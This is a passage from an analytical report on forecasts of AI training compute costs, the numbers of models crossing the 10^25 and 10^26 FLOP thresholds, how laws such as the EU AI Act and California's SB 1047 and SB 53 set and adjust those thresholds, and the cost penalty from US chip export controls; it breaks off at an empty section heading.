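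With the XPT forecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2090. Hadshar found that slower growth in spending contributed most to the delay, followed by slower growth in price-performance. The forecasters' estimate of $35 million for the largest training run was already too low in 2023. Some had multiplied current costs by a modest factor. One team cited Carey's analysis as a reason to expect low spending, since the old trend of 3.4-month doublings would have reached $200 billion by 2023 or 2024. The trend's failure was good evidence against growth that fast, but weak evidence that spending would stay near $35 million.

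When forecasting hardware, five of the eight forecasters in one team used an outdated list of chip prices, so they predicted future prices higher than the ones already available to buyers.

### Slow hardware and the opposite conclusion

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, also treated the cost of computation as a central constraint, but they expected hardware to improve slowly. They counted AGI as transformative only if it could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They multiplied the probabilities of ten necessary steps and got 0.4 percent. They gave a 16 percent probability to one of those steps, that running an AI equivalent to a human worker would cost less than $25 an hour.

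Their pessimism about hardware costs explains only part of this result. If cheap enough computation were certain, the product would rise to 2.5 percent. The other low estimates include a 40 percent chance of AI that learns faster than humans and a 46 percent chance of a massive expansion of chip and power production.

Whether $25 an hour is already enough depends on how much computation a human-equivalent worker needs. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour per H100, $25 rents nine of them, which together perform about 10^16 16-bit operations per second at peak. That matches Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computation, and is a hundred times Moravec's estimate and a hundredth of the AI Impacts median. Plausible estimates of the requirement differ by far more than any plausible error in forecasts of chip prices over the next few years. Rents rose during 2026, which gives some support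 to forecasts of slow progress, although purchase prices per unit of performance kept falling until at least the end of 2025.

### Errors by input

The table separates the errors for each forecast. For Cotra, algorithmic progress belongs in the last column because it reduces the compute needed.

| Forecast | Price of computation | Spending | Compute used or needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Roughly right | No forecast | Too little for training |
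| Kurzweil | 26 to 105 times too optimistic | No forecast | Brain estimate still disputed |
| Carey | Outcome within his range | $20 billion limit not reached | Trend 13,000 times too high by 2025 |
| Lohn and Musser | Outcome within or close to their range | Costs far below GDP | Growth of 11.5 times a year assumed, about 5 observed |
| Cotra, 2020 | 1.5 times too pessimistic, by rent | 1.6 to 2.5 times too high | Algorithmic gain about 65 times too low over five years |
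| XPT superforecasters | Improvement probably too slow | At least 11 times too low | Algorithmic progress too slow |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Too early to score | No forecast of training budgets | Human-equivalent requirement unknown |

Forecasts usually erred less on hardware prices than on the other inputs because hardware prices change more slowly. Over five years, confusing a two-year doubling time with a four-year one changes the result by a factor of 2.4. Extrapolating growth of 11.5 times a year when the true rate is 5 changes it by a factor of about 66. Kurzweil is the exception because he assumed that price-performance would improve at an ever faster rate.

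Wide ranges would have improved the forecast more than better point estimates. Marius Hobbhahn criticised Cotra's model for treating the price halving time and the rate of algorithmic progress as single numbers, which made its results look too certain. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

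## Projections for fixed training thresholds: first crossing, cost and number of models

A fixed compute threshold is easier to forecast than human-level AI because the amount of compute required is known. Forecasters still have to estimate what that compute will cost, when a developer will first train a model with it, and how many more models will cross the threshold.

### The cost of a threshold run

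A developer who rents chips pays for the number of chip-hours that the run takes:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The factor of 3,600 converts operations per second into operations per hour. In March 2024 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used this calculation in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* to estimate the cost of reaching the American and European thresholds. One of his examples assumes A100s rented for $0.80 an hour and run at 60 percent utilisation. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so at that utilisation it completes about 6.7 × 10^17 operations an hour. Reaching 10^26 operations takes 148 million chip-hours and costs $119 million.

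With H100s at 40 percent utilisation and $2 an hour, Clark estimated a cost of only $69 million for 10^26 FLOP and $7 million for 10^25 FLOP. He assumed that the H100s would calculate in an 8-bit floating-point format, which the A100 doesn't support. In 16-bit arithmetic, 10^26 FLOP would cost $140 million. He then multiplied his 8-bit figures by 1.5 to allow for bugs, cluster problems and other wasted time, giving $104 million and $10.4 million.

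Two forecasters who assume the same hardware rental price can still differ sixfold in their cost estimates for the same training run. Utilisation of 20 percent instead of 60 triples the cost, and training in 16-bit precision instead of 8-bit doubles it.

### When a given budget is enough

If computation per dollar doubles every T years, the cost of a fixed run halves every T years. A budget B is then enough from this date on:

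date = start + T × log₂(C₀ / B)

where C₀ is the cost at the start and the logarithm counts how many times the cost has to halve.

Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, made the best-known projection of this kind. He started from GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022. Epoch AI estimated that the final training run took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and cost $50 million. For the largest models, training compute had been doubling every 7.0 months. Computation per dollar had been doubling every 2.1 years, or 25.2 months. Scharre obtained the growth in cost by subtracting one rate from the other:

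1/7.0 − 1/25.2 ≈ 1/9.7

The cost of the largest run should therefore double every 9.7 months. At the projected rate of compute growth, the largest run would go from GPT-4's compute to 10^26 FLOP, 4.8 times as much, in about 16 months. Scharre projected the first crossing for early 2024. Over those 16 months, the cost of the largest run would rise from $50 million to about $155 million. After that, the cost of 10^26 operations would fall only as fast as hardware improved, reaching about $30 million in 2029. All amounts are in 2022 dollars.

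The next table shows when the same run would cost $10 million under the doubling times that other researchers have published. The cost starts at $155 million in early 2024, so it has to halve almost four times.

| Doubling time in years | Basis | Wait in years | Year when 10^26 FLOP costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.08 | Huang's 2018 claim about speed | 4.3 | 2028 |
| 1.7 | Epoch AI, AI chips sold in 2023–2025 | 6.7 | 2030 |
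| 2.1 | Epoch AI, machine learning chips, 2010–2023 | 8.3 | 2032 |
| 2.46 | Epoch AI, 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 9.7 | 2033 |
| 4.4 | AI Impacts, as Epoch AI cited it | 17.4 | 2041 |

The first row uses a claim about speed as if it were about cost, a mistake that a reader of Nvidia's publicity could easily make. Without that row, the dates still span 11 years. Most of that span comes from the last row, which uses older data on all kinds of GPUs in 32-bit arithmetic. The other three estimates fall within about three years of each other, but that is roughly the error to expect from any one of them if prices follow a random walk like the one Farmer and Lafond fitted to other technologies.

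An error in the starting cost matters less. If the run cost twice the assumed amount in 2024, every date in the table would be one doubling time later. The formula also assumes a constant budget. If a developer's budget starts at $10 million and grows 20 percent a year, the wait at a 2.1-year doubling time falls from 8.3 years to 5.4.

### The first crossing and the frontier since then

Grok-3, the first model in Epoch AI's records above 10^26 FLOP, came out in February 2025, about a year later than Scharre had projected. Epoch AI had also expected the largest models to pass that level in 2024 if compute kept growing fourfold a year.

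Both projections were closer than Grok-3's release date suggests. Frontier training runs last about 100 days, and at a steady pace a run of that length using Grok-3's estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP would pass 10^26 after about 22 days. Even if xAI released the model on the day training ended, the run would still have crossed the threshold before the end of 2024. Scharre's growth rate was also close. Extended to the start of 2025, it gives about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, somewhat less than Grok-3 used.

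xAI may not have been the only developer to cross the threshold that winter. OpenAI also released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI inferred from its test scores that it took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold. But Epoch AI's own cost estimate of about $400 million would have bought nearly 3 × 10^26 16-bit operations at the rents of late 2024. Some observers also took Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in the same month, for a 10^26 model. Anthropic corrected this in a message to the business professor Ethan Mollick, whose note Willison reproduced on his blog. The company said that the model fell below that level and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

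Growth has been slower since then. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. According to Parekh, the New York Times put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 FLOP in October. If the compute used in the largest run had grown fivefold a year from Grok-3 onwards, it would have passed 10^27 FLOP in August 2025.

Scharre also made a second projection, in which growth slows. Costs initially double every 9.7 months, and the doubling time lengthens by 1.5 months each year because each doubling is harder to pay for. Hardware progress also begins to slow in 2027. The table shows both projections. The figures for 2026 follow from his growth rates, and the others are his own.

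| Projection for the largest run | 2024 | 2026 | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth, FLOP | 2.3 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^27 | 8.0 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^29 |
| Constant growth, cost | $280 million | $1.5 billion | $3.6 billion | $50 billion |
| Slowing growth, FLOP | 1.8 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 2.6 × 10^27 | 1.9 × 10^28 |
| Slowing growth, cost | $220 million | $0.7 billion | $1.2 billion | $4.3 billion |

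The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is close to the slowing projection and well under half of the other projection. Some of this closeness is luck, since Scharre called the 1.5 months arbitrary. The slowdown also seems to have a different cause from the one he had in mind. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, companies were using a lot of their compute for experiments to find better training methods before committing to a very large run. xAI had pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but Grok 4 was not clearly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

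By late 2026, hardware existed for much larger training runs. The biggest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At 40 percent utilisation, it could perform 10^27 16-bit operations in about 20 days. Meta's Hyperion, which should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, could pass 10^28 in 100 days. The dates of the next crossings therefore depend mainly on whether a developer uses a whole data centre for one model.

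### What 10^26 operations cost in 2026

On Scharre's trend, 10^26 FLOP should have cost about $80 million at the start of 2026 and $64 million in October, or roughly $70 million after adjusting for inflation since 2022. The table applies the cost formula to actual prices from the last quarter of 2026, with 40 percent utilisation throughout. The GB300 rate is an estimate of what Microsoft pays the data centre company IREN.

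| Chip and hourly price | Number format | Millions of chip-hours | Cost of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, completed rentals, $2.74 | 16-bit | 70 | $192 million |
| H100, completed rentals, $2.74 | 8-bit | 35 | $96 million |
| B200, SemiAnalysis price, $6.62 | 16-bit | 31 | $204 million |
| B200, SemiAnalysis price, $6.62 | 8-bit | 15 | $102 million |
| B200, SemiAnalysis price, $6.62 | 4-bit | 8 | $51 million |
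| GB300, five-year contract, $2.30 | 16-bit | 28 | $64 million |
| GB300, five-year contract, $2.30 | 8-bit | 14 | $32 million |

A developer who rented H100s and trained in 16 bits paid about three times what the trend implied. Each dollar of hourly rent per H100 adds $70 million to the cost of such a run, so the rent would have had to be about $1 an hour to match the trend. At the contract rents of spring 2024, the run would have cost $165 million, close to Scharre's $155 million. Most of the gap opened during the 2026 shortage.

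The trend held almost exactly for Microsoft. Scharre's starting point is also a large customer's price, since his $50 million for GPT-4 works out to about $1.07 per chip-hour if OpenAI used A100s at 40 percent utilisation. His projection is therefore best read as a forecast of what big developers pay. At the prices in the table, a 16-bit run the size of GPT-6 Astra would cost about $0.6 billion on a five-year contract and $1.7 billion on rented H100s, compared with $0.7 billion in Scharre's slowing projection for 2026.

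But universities and small companies usually rent compute. Their cost starts at $192 million in October 2026 and, if it halves every 2.1 years, falls to $10 million in late 2035 instead of 2032. Training in 8 bits halves the cost, which would bring the date forward by 2.1 years and make up most of the delay.

### Why a given ability gets cheaper faster than a given amount of compute

Scharre also allowed for better algorithms. He assumed that algorithmic efficiency for language models doubles every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 13 months. Combined with cheaper hardware, it halves the cost of a given ability every 6.3 months:

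1/8.4 + 1/25.2 = 1/6.3

Better algorithms account for three quarters of this rate. At this pace, a model as capable as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 FLOP would cost about $10 million to train by 2026 and less than $1 million by 2028, but the cost of performing 10^26 operations would not fall to $10 million until 2032.

The date when the operations cost $10 million also depends more on hardware than the date when the ability does. If computation per dollar doubled only every 4.4 years, the first date would be nine years later and the second about four months later.

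The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. When Epoch AI published its model-count projection in 2025, it cited estimates from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. With hardware improving at Scharre's rate, these put the $10 million model between mid-2025 and the beginning of 2027. GPT-3 provides a rough check. Pilz and colleagues report that training it took at least $4.6 million of cloud computing in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. If that claim was accurate, cheaper hardware would explain a factor of about 1.9, and the remaining factor of five amounts to 2.3-fold algorithmic progress a year.

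More recently, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, collected data on the cost of running models on science, mathematics and programming tests between April 2024 and November 2025. They regressed the logarithm of that cost on the model's score and the date to estimate how quickly a given score became cheaper. For the models that offered the best value, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

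Some of that fall reflects thinner profit margins. To remove this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which sell close to cost because any company can host them. They then divided the fall in those models' prices by the improvement in hardware and estimated that algorithmic progress was about threefold a year.

The result is close to Scharre's 2.7-fold, but it measures the cost of running a model, not training it. A developer can make a small, cheap-to-run model perform well by training it on a large model's answers (distillation), but somebody has to train the large model first. Gundlach and colleagues' rate is therefore weaker evidence about training costs than a reader might infer from how closely the two numbers agree.

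Algorithmic progress also changes which capabilities a fixed threshold covers. Scharre calculated that by 2028 a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model of 2024 with only 10^24 FLOP, far below the threshold. Models trained with 10^26 FLOP also become more capable with each new year's algorithms.

### Cheaper compute widens access and extends the leaders' reach

Falling costs might seem to let smaller developers catch up. Pilz and colleagues argue that they mostly do not, because the leaders benefit from the same improvements. Their model has two steps:

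performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h is hardware price-performance and f_a is algorithmic efficiency, which converts operations into performance. Improving either one produces the access effect described earlier. It also increases the performance that a given amount of money buys, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect.

Suppose a dollar buys 10^18 FLOP. A company with $1 billion can then perform 10^27 FLOP, and a university with $10 million can perform 10^25. If compute becomes ten times cheaper, the university can perform 10^26 FLOP and the company 10^28. The university can now train some models that only the company could train before, but the company still has a hundred times as much compute. If the company also spends ten times as much, it will have a thousand times as much compute as the university.

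New abilities, including dangerous ones, should therefore appear first in the models of the largest investors and reach others later. Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments can deal with the most severe risks by overseeing a few large developers, but only until others catch up. That is also how long there is to prepare defences.

The argument has exceptions, several of which the paper discusses. Performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so more compute gives the leader no useful improvement and others can catch up. A leader can also give away its advantage by publishing a model's weights, after which nobody else has to pay for the training. But a leader that keeps its algorithmic discoveries secret can pull further ahead.

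The basic version of the model also assumes that hardware prices improve equally for everyone. In 2026 they improved less for developers who rented than for those with long contracts, so the access effect was weaker for the renters.

### How many models will pass the thresholds

Kumar and Manning started from the total compute used for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of a detailed forecast (3.4-fold) and the historical rate (6.3-fold). They assigned 40 percent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

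They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In the data for 2017 to 2023, models ten times as large received about ten times as much compute in total. Each tenfold range of model size therefore contains roughly the same number of models, and the number of new models per year above a threshold X works out to about

N = (1/s) × ln(M / X)

where M is the compute of the largest model and s is its share of all training compute that year. Kumar and Manning drew s at random between 5 and 50 percent, with a typical value of about 16 percent. A share of 50 percent leaves room for at most two models of the largest size, while a share of 5 percent leaves room for 20. They ran the simulation 1,000 times with different values of s and of the growth rates.

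This formula simplifies their simulation but reproduces its main results. With s at 16 percent, it gives about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest one. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. The number stays steady because the formula depends only on the ratio of M to X, which in this case is always ten. For a fixed threshold, the ratio grows as M does. If M rises 4.1-fold a year, each year brings about nine more new models than the year before, so the total grows faster than linearly but more slowly than exponentially.

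The formula also shows why chip prices have little influence on the count. If the price of computation suddenly halved and budgets stayed the same, M would double, which would add only about four models a year. The concentration of compute matters more, since varying it within Kumar and Manning's range can change the number of models near the frontier by a factor of ten.

Epoch AI started from the compute of each year's largest training run instead of the total. It estimated this from cluster cost, hardware price-performance and run length, which it expected to start at 100 days and grow by about 13 percent a year. It then assumed that other models would be distributed below the largest one as they were from 2010 to 2024, and drew each year's notable models at random from that distribution.

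Epoch AI varied three of the inputs to create three scenarios:

| Input or result for 2030 | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| New notable models that year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| New models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total models above 10^26 FLOP | 61 | 235 | 528 |

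In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters that were under construction in 2025, then stop increasing their investment. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy, and power stations are built unusually fast. Epoch AI checked whether each scenario's electricity needs were plausible. The median scenario needs about 50 gigawatts for training in 2030, half of the roughly 100 gigawatts that Epoch AI expected all AI data centres to have by then. The aggressive scenario needs 700 gigawatts, which Epoch AI considered possible but unlikely. Epoch AI had already reduced the investment figures in both scenarios because the first versions required too much power.

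The next table compares the two forecasts. The ranges for Kumar and Manning are 90 percent intervals. The ranges for Epoch AI run from the conservative to the aggressive scenario and have no stated probability.

| End of year | Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 30 (10–80) |
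| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | – |
| 2029 | – | – | 235 (61–528) |

Epoch AI's median is higher in every year that both forecasts cover, and by the end of 2027 it is 1.7 times as high. The forecasts still agree well given their different methods, but they aren't independent, since both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models. At the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the database should miss a growing share of models as models of that size become common.

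### The count so far

Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and all the observed counts fell within their 90 percent intervals. This test gives only limited support because they had used data from the same years to set the method's parameters. The result for 2024 is better evidence, although they had fixed the size of the largest model to match GPT-4o. The method estimated 23 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of that year, and Epoch AI had found 24.

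By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 such models from 12 developers. If new ones kept appearing at the same rate, the total would have reached about 42 by the end of the year, close to the forecast of 45. In 2024, Clark predicted that the European threshold would affect more companies than its drafters expected, and guessed that Mistral Large was above it. Epoch AI later estimated that training Mistral Large took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's list also includes models from Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

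The count of 33 is an estimate, and Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 compute figures as high-precision. Six models are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a small overestimate could mean they are below the threshold. Another 22 models are probably below it, but Epoch AI could not rule out that they exceed it. If all 22 did, the total in mid-2025 would have been 55, already above the median forecast for the end of that year.

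The forecasts for 10^26 FLOP are harder to check because many developers don't publish their training compute. Models with published estimates above that level include Grok-3, Grok 4, GPT-6 Astra and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Both forecasts were for far more models by the end of 2026, but a short list of known cases is weak evidence that the forecasts were too high.

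The size of the largest runs gives some indirect evidence of how many models exceed 10^26 FLOP. Putting 5 × 10^26 FLOP for 2025 and 10^27 for 2026 into the formula for N, with s at 16 percent, gives about 10 new models above the threshold in 2025 and 15 in 2026. The total of 25 is close to Kumar and Manning's median of 24, so the slower growth of the frontier has not undermined their forecast. If the largest model took half of all training compute in each year, the total would be only about eight.

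## How laws and export controls have allowed for cheaper computing

The people who wrote compute thresholds into law knew that cheaper computing would push more developers over them. Most gave an official the power to change the threshold, and some added a second threshold in dollars. Chip export controls, a related kind of rule, set limits on a chip's performance instead of the size of a training run.

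### Where the numbers came from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Scharre, the administration chose that number because it was higher than any publicly known model had used. It wanted information about models whose abilities nobody had yet seen, and had no evidence that models became dangerous at that size. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data, since a specialised model can be risky with far less compute.

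Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra had already passed this threshold when European legislators chose it. The developer of such a model has to evaluate it, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also apply the same requirements to a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones.

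The table lists the main measures and their status in late 2026.

| Measure | Training compute | Additional test | Who can change the number | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | None | Secretary of Commerce | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Rebuttal or designation | European Commission | In force |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | Compute cost over $100 million | A new state office | Vetoed in September 2024 |
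| AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 | None | Bureau of Industry and Security | Rescinded in 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million revenue for the strictest rules | State reassesses it every year | Enacted |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | 10^26 | Duties depend on developer's size | Commerce Department | Before Congress, since revised |

New York and Illinois now use California's definition, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). New York's RAISE Act originally had a $100 million cost test and covered distilled models, but legislators removed both provisions in March 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists these three states as those that have enacted oversight laws for frontier AI.

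*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main federal proposals: the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a House draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The version of the FRONTIER Act that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July applied above a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, which the Commerce Department could adjust by rule (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). Trahan has since revised the bill. It is less clear whether the other two bills would use training compute to decide which models the regulator examines.

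A fourth proposal, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, would lower the American threshold to the European one. The draft, which leaked to the press in October, classified models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. The technology investor David Sacks objected that this would eventually include most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). At the prices of late 2026, 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic cost roughly $6 million to $20 million, which many start-ups can afford. Despite the draft's low threshold, Hashim (2026) calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

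### Should a threshold rise or fall?

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", and gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of possible reasons. Better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less compute, so a regulator concerned about that ability would lower the threshold. But cheaper hardware lets smaller developers exceed the threshold, and a regulator who wants to supervise only the leading developers would raise it.

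By late 2026 the two approaches led to thresholds that differed by a factor of 200. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every 8.4 months, as Scharre assumed, it fell about 20-fold in the three years after EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023. The threshold would have had to drop to about 5 × 10^23 to stay at the same level of ability. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest known training run, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27, would have risen to about 10^26. Article 51 has no formula for choosing between the two approaches.

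Heim and Koessler argue that whether to raise or lower the threshold also depends on what regulators learn about the models. It should rise if models above it turn out to pose little risk, and it could also rise if society gets better at withstanding attacks and accidents. Scharre gives a reason to keep it fixed. As algorithms improve, a fixed threshold covers more capable models each year, so it gives some protection against the spread of abilities that only the leaders once had.

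The Commission has not used its power. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The rules became enforceable in August with the threshold still at 10^25. A fixed review date might have helped. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites a survey in which American agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear review interval. California's SB 53 has such an interval, but it requires only a reassessment.

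California's law counts both integer and floating-point operations, while Article 51 mentions only floating-point ones. On a literal reading, a developer who trained partly in an integer format could leave those operations out of the European total. Neither law adjusts for how many bits each operation uses.

### When a dollar test and a FLOP test disagree

California legislators added the $100 million test to SB 1047 after critics objected that falling prices would bring ever more models above 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, call this probably the most common criticism of the bill's threshold. A model had to meet both tests, and the developer was to calculate the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. The bill therefore had an effective threshold of

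max(10^26 FLOP, $100 million × FLOP per dollar)

The two tests give the same threshold, 10^26 FLOP, when a dollar buys 10^18 FLOP, and the FLOP test keeps it there if computing becomes more expensive. If computing becomes cheaper, the dollar test sets a higher threshold. The next table applies the formula to actual rental prices, at 40 percent utilisation.

| Chip and hourly rent | Number format | FLOP that $100 million buys | Effective threshold |
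|---|---|---|---|
| H100, October 2025, $1.70 | 16-bit | 0.8 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| H100, October 2025, $1.70 | 8-bit | 1.7 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| H100, March 2026, $2.35 | 16-bit | 0.6 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| H100, March 2026, $2.35 | 8-bit | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| B200, December 2026, $6.62 | 4-bit | 2.0 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^26 |

An 8-bit training run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP would have cost about $90 million in October 2025, so the bill would not have applied to it. Five months later the same run would have cost $124 million, enough for the bill to apply.

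The choice of price index could also have decided whether the bill covered a model. In mid-October 2026, an 8-bit run of just over 10^26 FLOP on H100s cost $96 million at the price of completed rentals and $124 million at the median advertised price. A developer could reasonably have called either the average market price. Shorter number formats would also have reduced the bill's coverage.

Over longer periods, the dollar test would have raised the threshold considerably. On Scharre's trend, the cost of 10^26 FLOP fell from $155 million in early 2024 to $100 million in the spring of 2025. The effective threshold would then double every 2.1 years, reaching nearly 5 × 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030. If price-performance grew 30 percent a year instead, the threshold would reach about 3 × 10^26. The test would still cover the largest models, since they cost several hundred million dollars to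 train, but it would exempt developers who reach the same amount of compute later and more cheaply.

Whether that is desirable depends on the law's purpose. With a dollar test, the law continues to apply only to developers who can afford to comply. But a law meant to catch dangerous abilities would miss more of them every year, because a model can be just as dangerous when it is cheaper to train.

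Chip prices don't directly affect the $500 million revenue test in SB 53, so the test doesn't require these calculations. But it applies only to the strictest rules. A start-up with little revenue still has the basic duties if it trains a model above 10^26 operations, and falling prices will allow more start-ups to do so.

### A threshold that follows the largest model

Kumar and Manning discuss a threshold tied to the training compute of the largest existing model. For example, a regulator could apply its rules to any new model trained with at least a tenth of that compute, and update the threshold every three months. In their median forecast, such a rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. With a fixed threshold of 10^26, their medians imply that the annual number would rise from 7 in 2025 to 34 in 2028.

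The workload would vary from year to year but have no upward trend. The 90 percent interval for a single year runs from about 6 to 35 models. From 2020 to 2023, the actual counts were 7, 19, 16 and 11. A regulator would need enough staff for a year with twice the expected number, but would not have to keep expanding.

The number of models in a band is roughly proportional to the band's width on a logarithmic scale. Kumar and Manning expect 6 to 8 models a year within a factor of about three of the largest model, and 20 to 24 within a factor of about 30.

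At the end of 2023, when Gemini Ultra was the largest model at 5 × 10^25, this moving threshold would have been a tenth of that, or 5 × 10^24. By late 2026 it would have risen to almost 10^26, a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute. That is close to the fixed threshold the Biden administration set, which was in effect three years ahead of the moving one.

A moving threshold has practical problems. The regulator would need confidential reports from developers to know where the threshold is, and one very large run could exempt many others from the rules. If a developer trained a model with 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would jump to 10^27 and a new model the size of GPT-6 Astra might no longer be covered. That makes sense if regulators mainly want to study new abilities as they appear, but less sense if models of that size are dangerous in themselves, because the existence of a larger model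 would not make them safer.

EU law already defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, but it presumes a model has them if its training used more than a fixed number of operations. The Center for Data Innovation recommends that Congress have a federal centre develop a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition would address the risk more directly, but developers would find it harder to tell before training whether the rules will apply.

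### Why a fixed limit on chips gets stricter

Export controls use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more and very fast connections to other chips. The A100's TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the limit.

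Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, whose slower connections made them legal to sell. The Commerce Department banned those too in 2023. Later rules also limit performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the die, so that a seller can't avoid the limit by offering many small, powerful chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of about 2,370 is just under a separate limit of 2,400.

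The export limit stays the same while new chips get faster, so the gap between the best chip and the best one that can legally be exported keeps growing. The A100, released in 2020, exceeds the limit of 4,800 by only 4 percent. The H100 scores 3.3 times the limit, the B300 almost 12 times and Rubin 29 times. Scharre reports that Commerce officials intended this effect, since they expected to leave the limit unchanged as chips advanced.

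A buyer can partly make up for slower chips by using more of them, so the extra cost depends on price-performance. Scharre assumed that restricted developers would get no improvements after 2020, the year of the A100, while everyone else's price-performance doubled every 2.1 years. The cost penalty is then

2^((year − 2020) / 2.1)

This gives a cost penalty of about 2 times in 2022, 4 times in 2024, 5 times in 2025 and 10 times in 2027. A frontier model that cost $280 million in 2024 would have cost a restricted developer about $1 billion. The 2027 figure is sensitive to the doubling time, and Epoch AI's range of 1.6 to 2.9 years would put it between 5 and 21 times.

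Scharre presents this as the effect of perfectly enforced controls, with no smuggling, no progress in China's own chip industry and no access to foreign data centres. He also leaves out the difficulty of running many more old chips together, which would raise the cost further. The actual cost could therefore be higher or lower than his formula gives.

### How long the restrictions delay a developer

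Restricted developers can still use better algorithms if other researchers publish them. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every 8.4 months, they make up for a tenfold penalty in 8.4 × log₂(10) months, or about 28 months. This matches Scharre's conclusion that restricted developers could reproduce a frontier model's abilities two to three years later.

Some of his longer examples underestimate costs. He calculates that a model costing $1.5 billion in 2026 would initially cost a restricted developer over $10 billion, falling to about $50 million by 2030, and attributes the whole fall to algorithms. But a 200-fold drop in four years requires costs to halve every 6.3 months, which is his rate for algorithms and new hardware combined. With algorithms alone, costs would fall about 50-fold, to roughly $200 million, and many more developers would be unable to afford the model than at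 $50 million.

The delay would also be longer if leading companies kept their methods secret. Scharre noted in 2024 that some had begun to do so.

### What happened to the export limits

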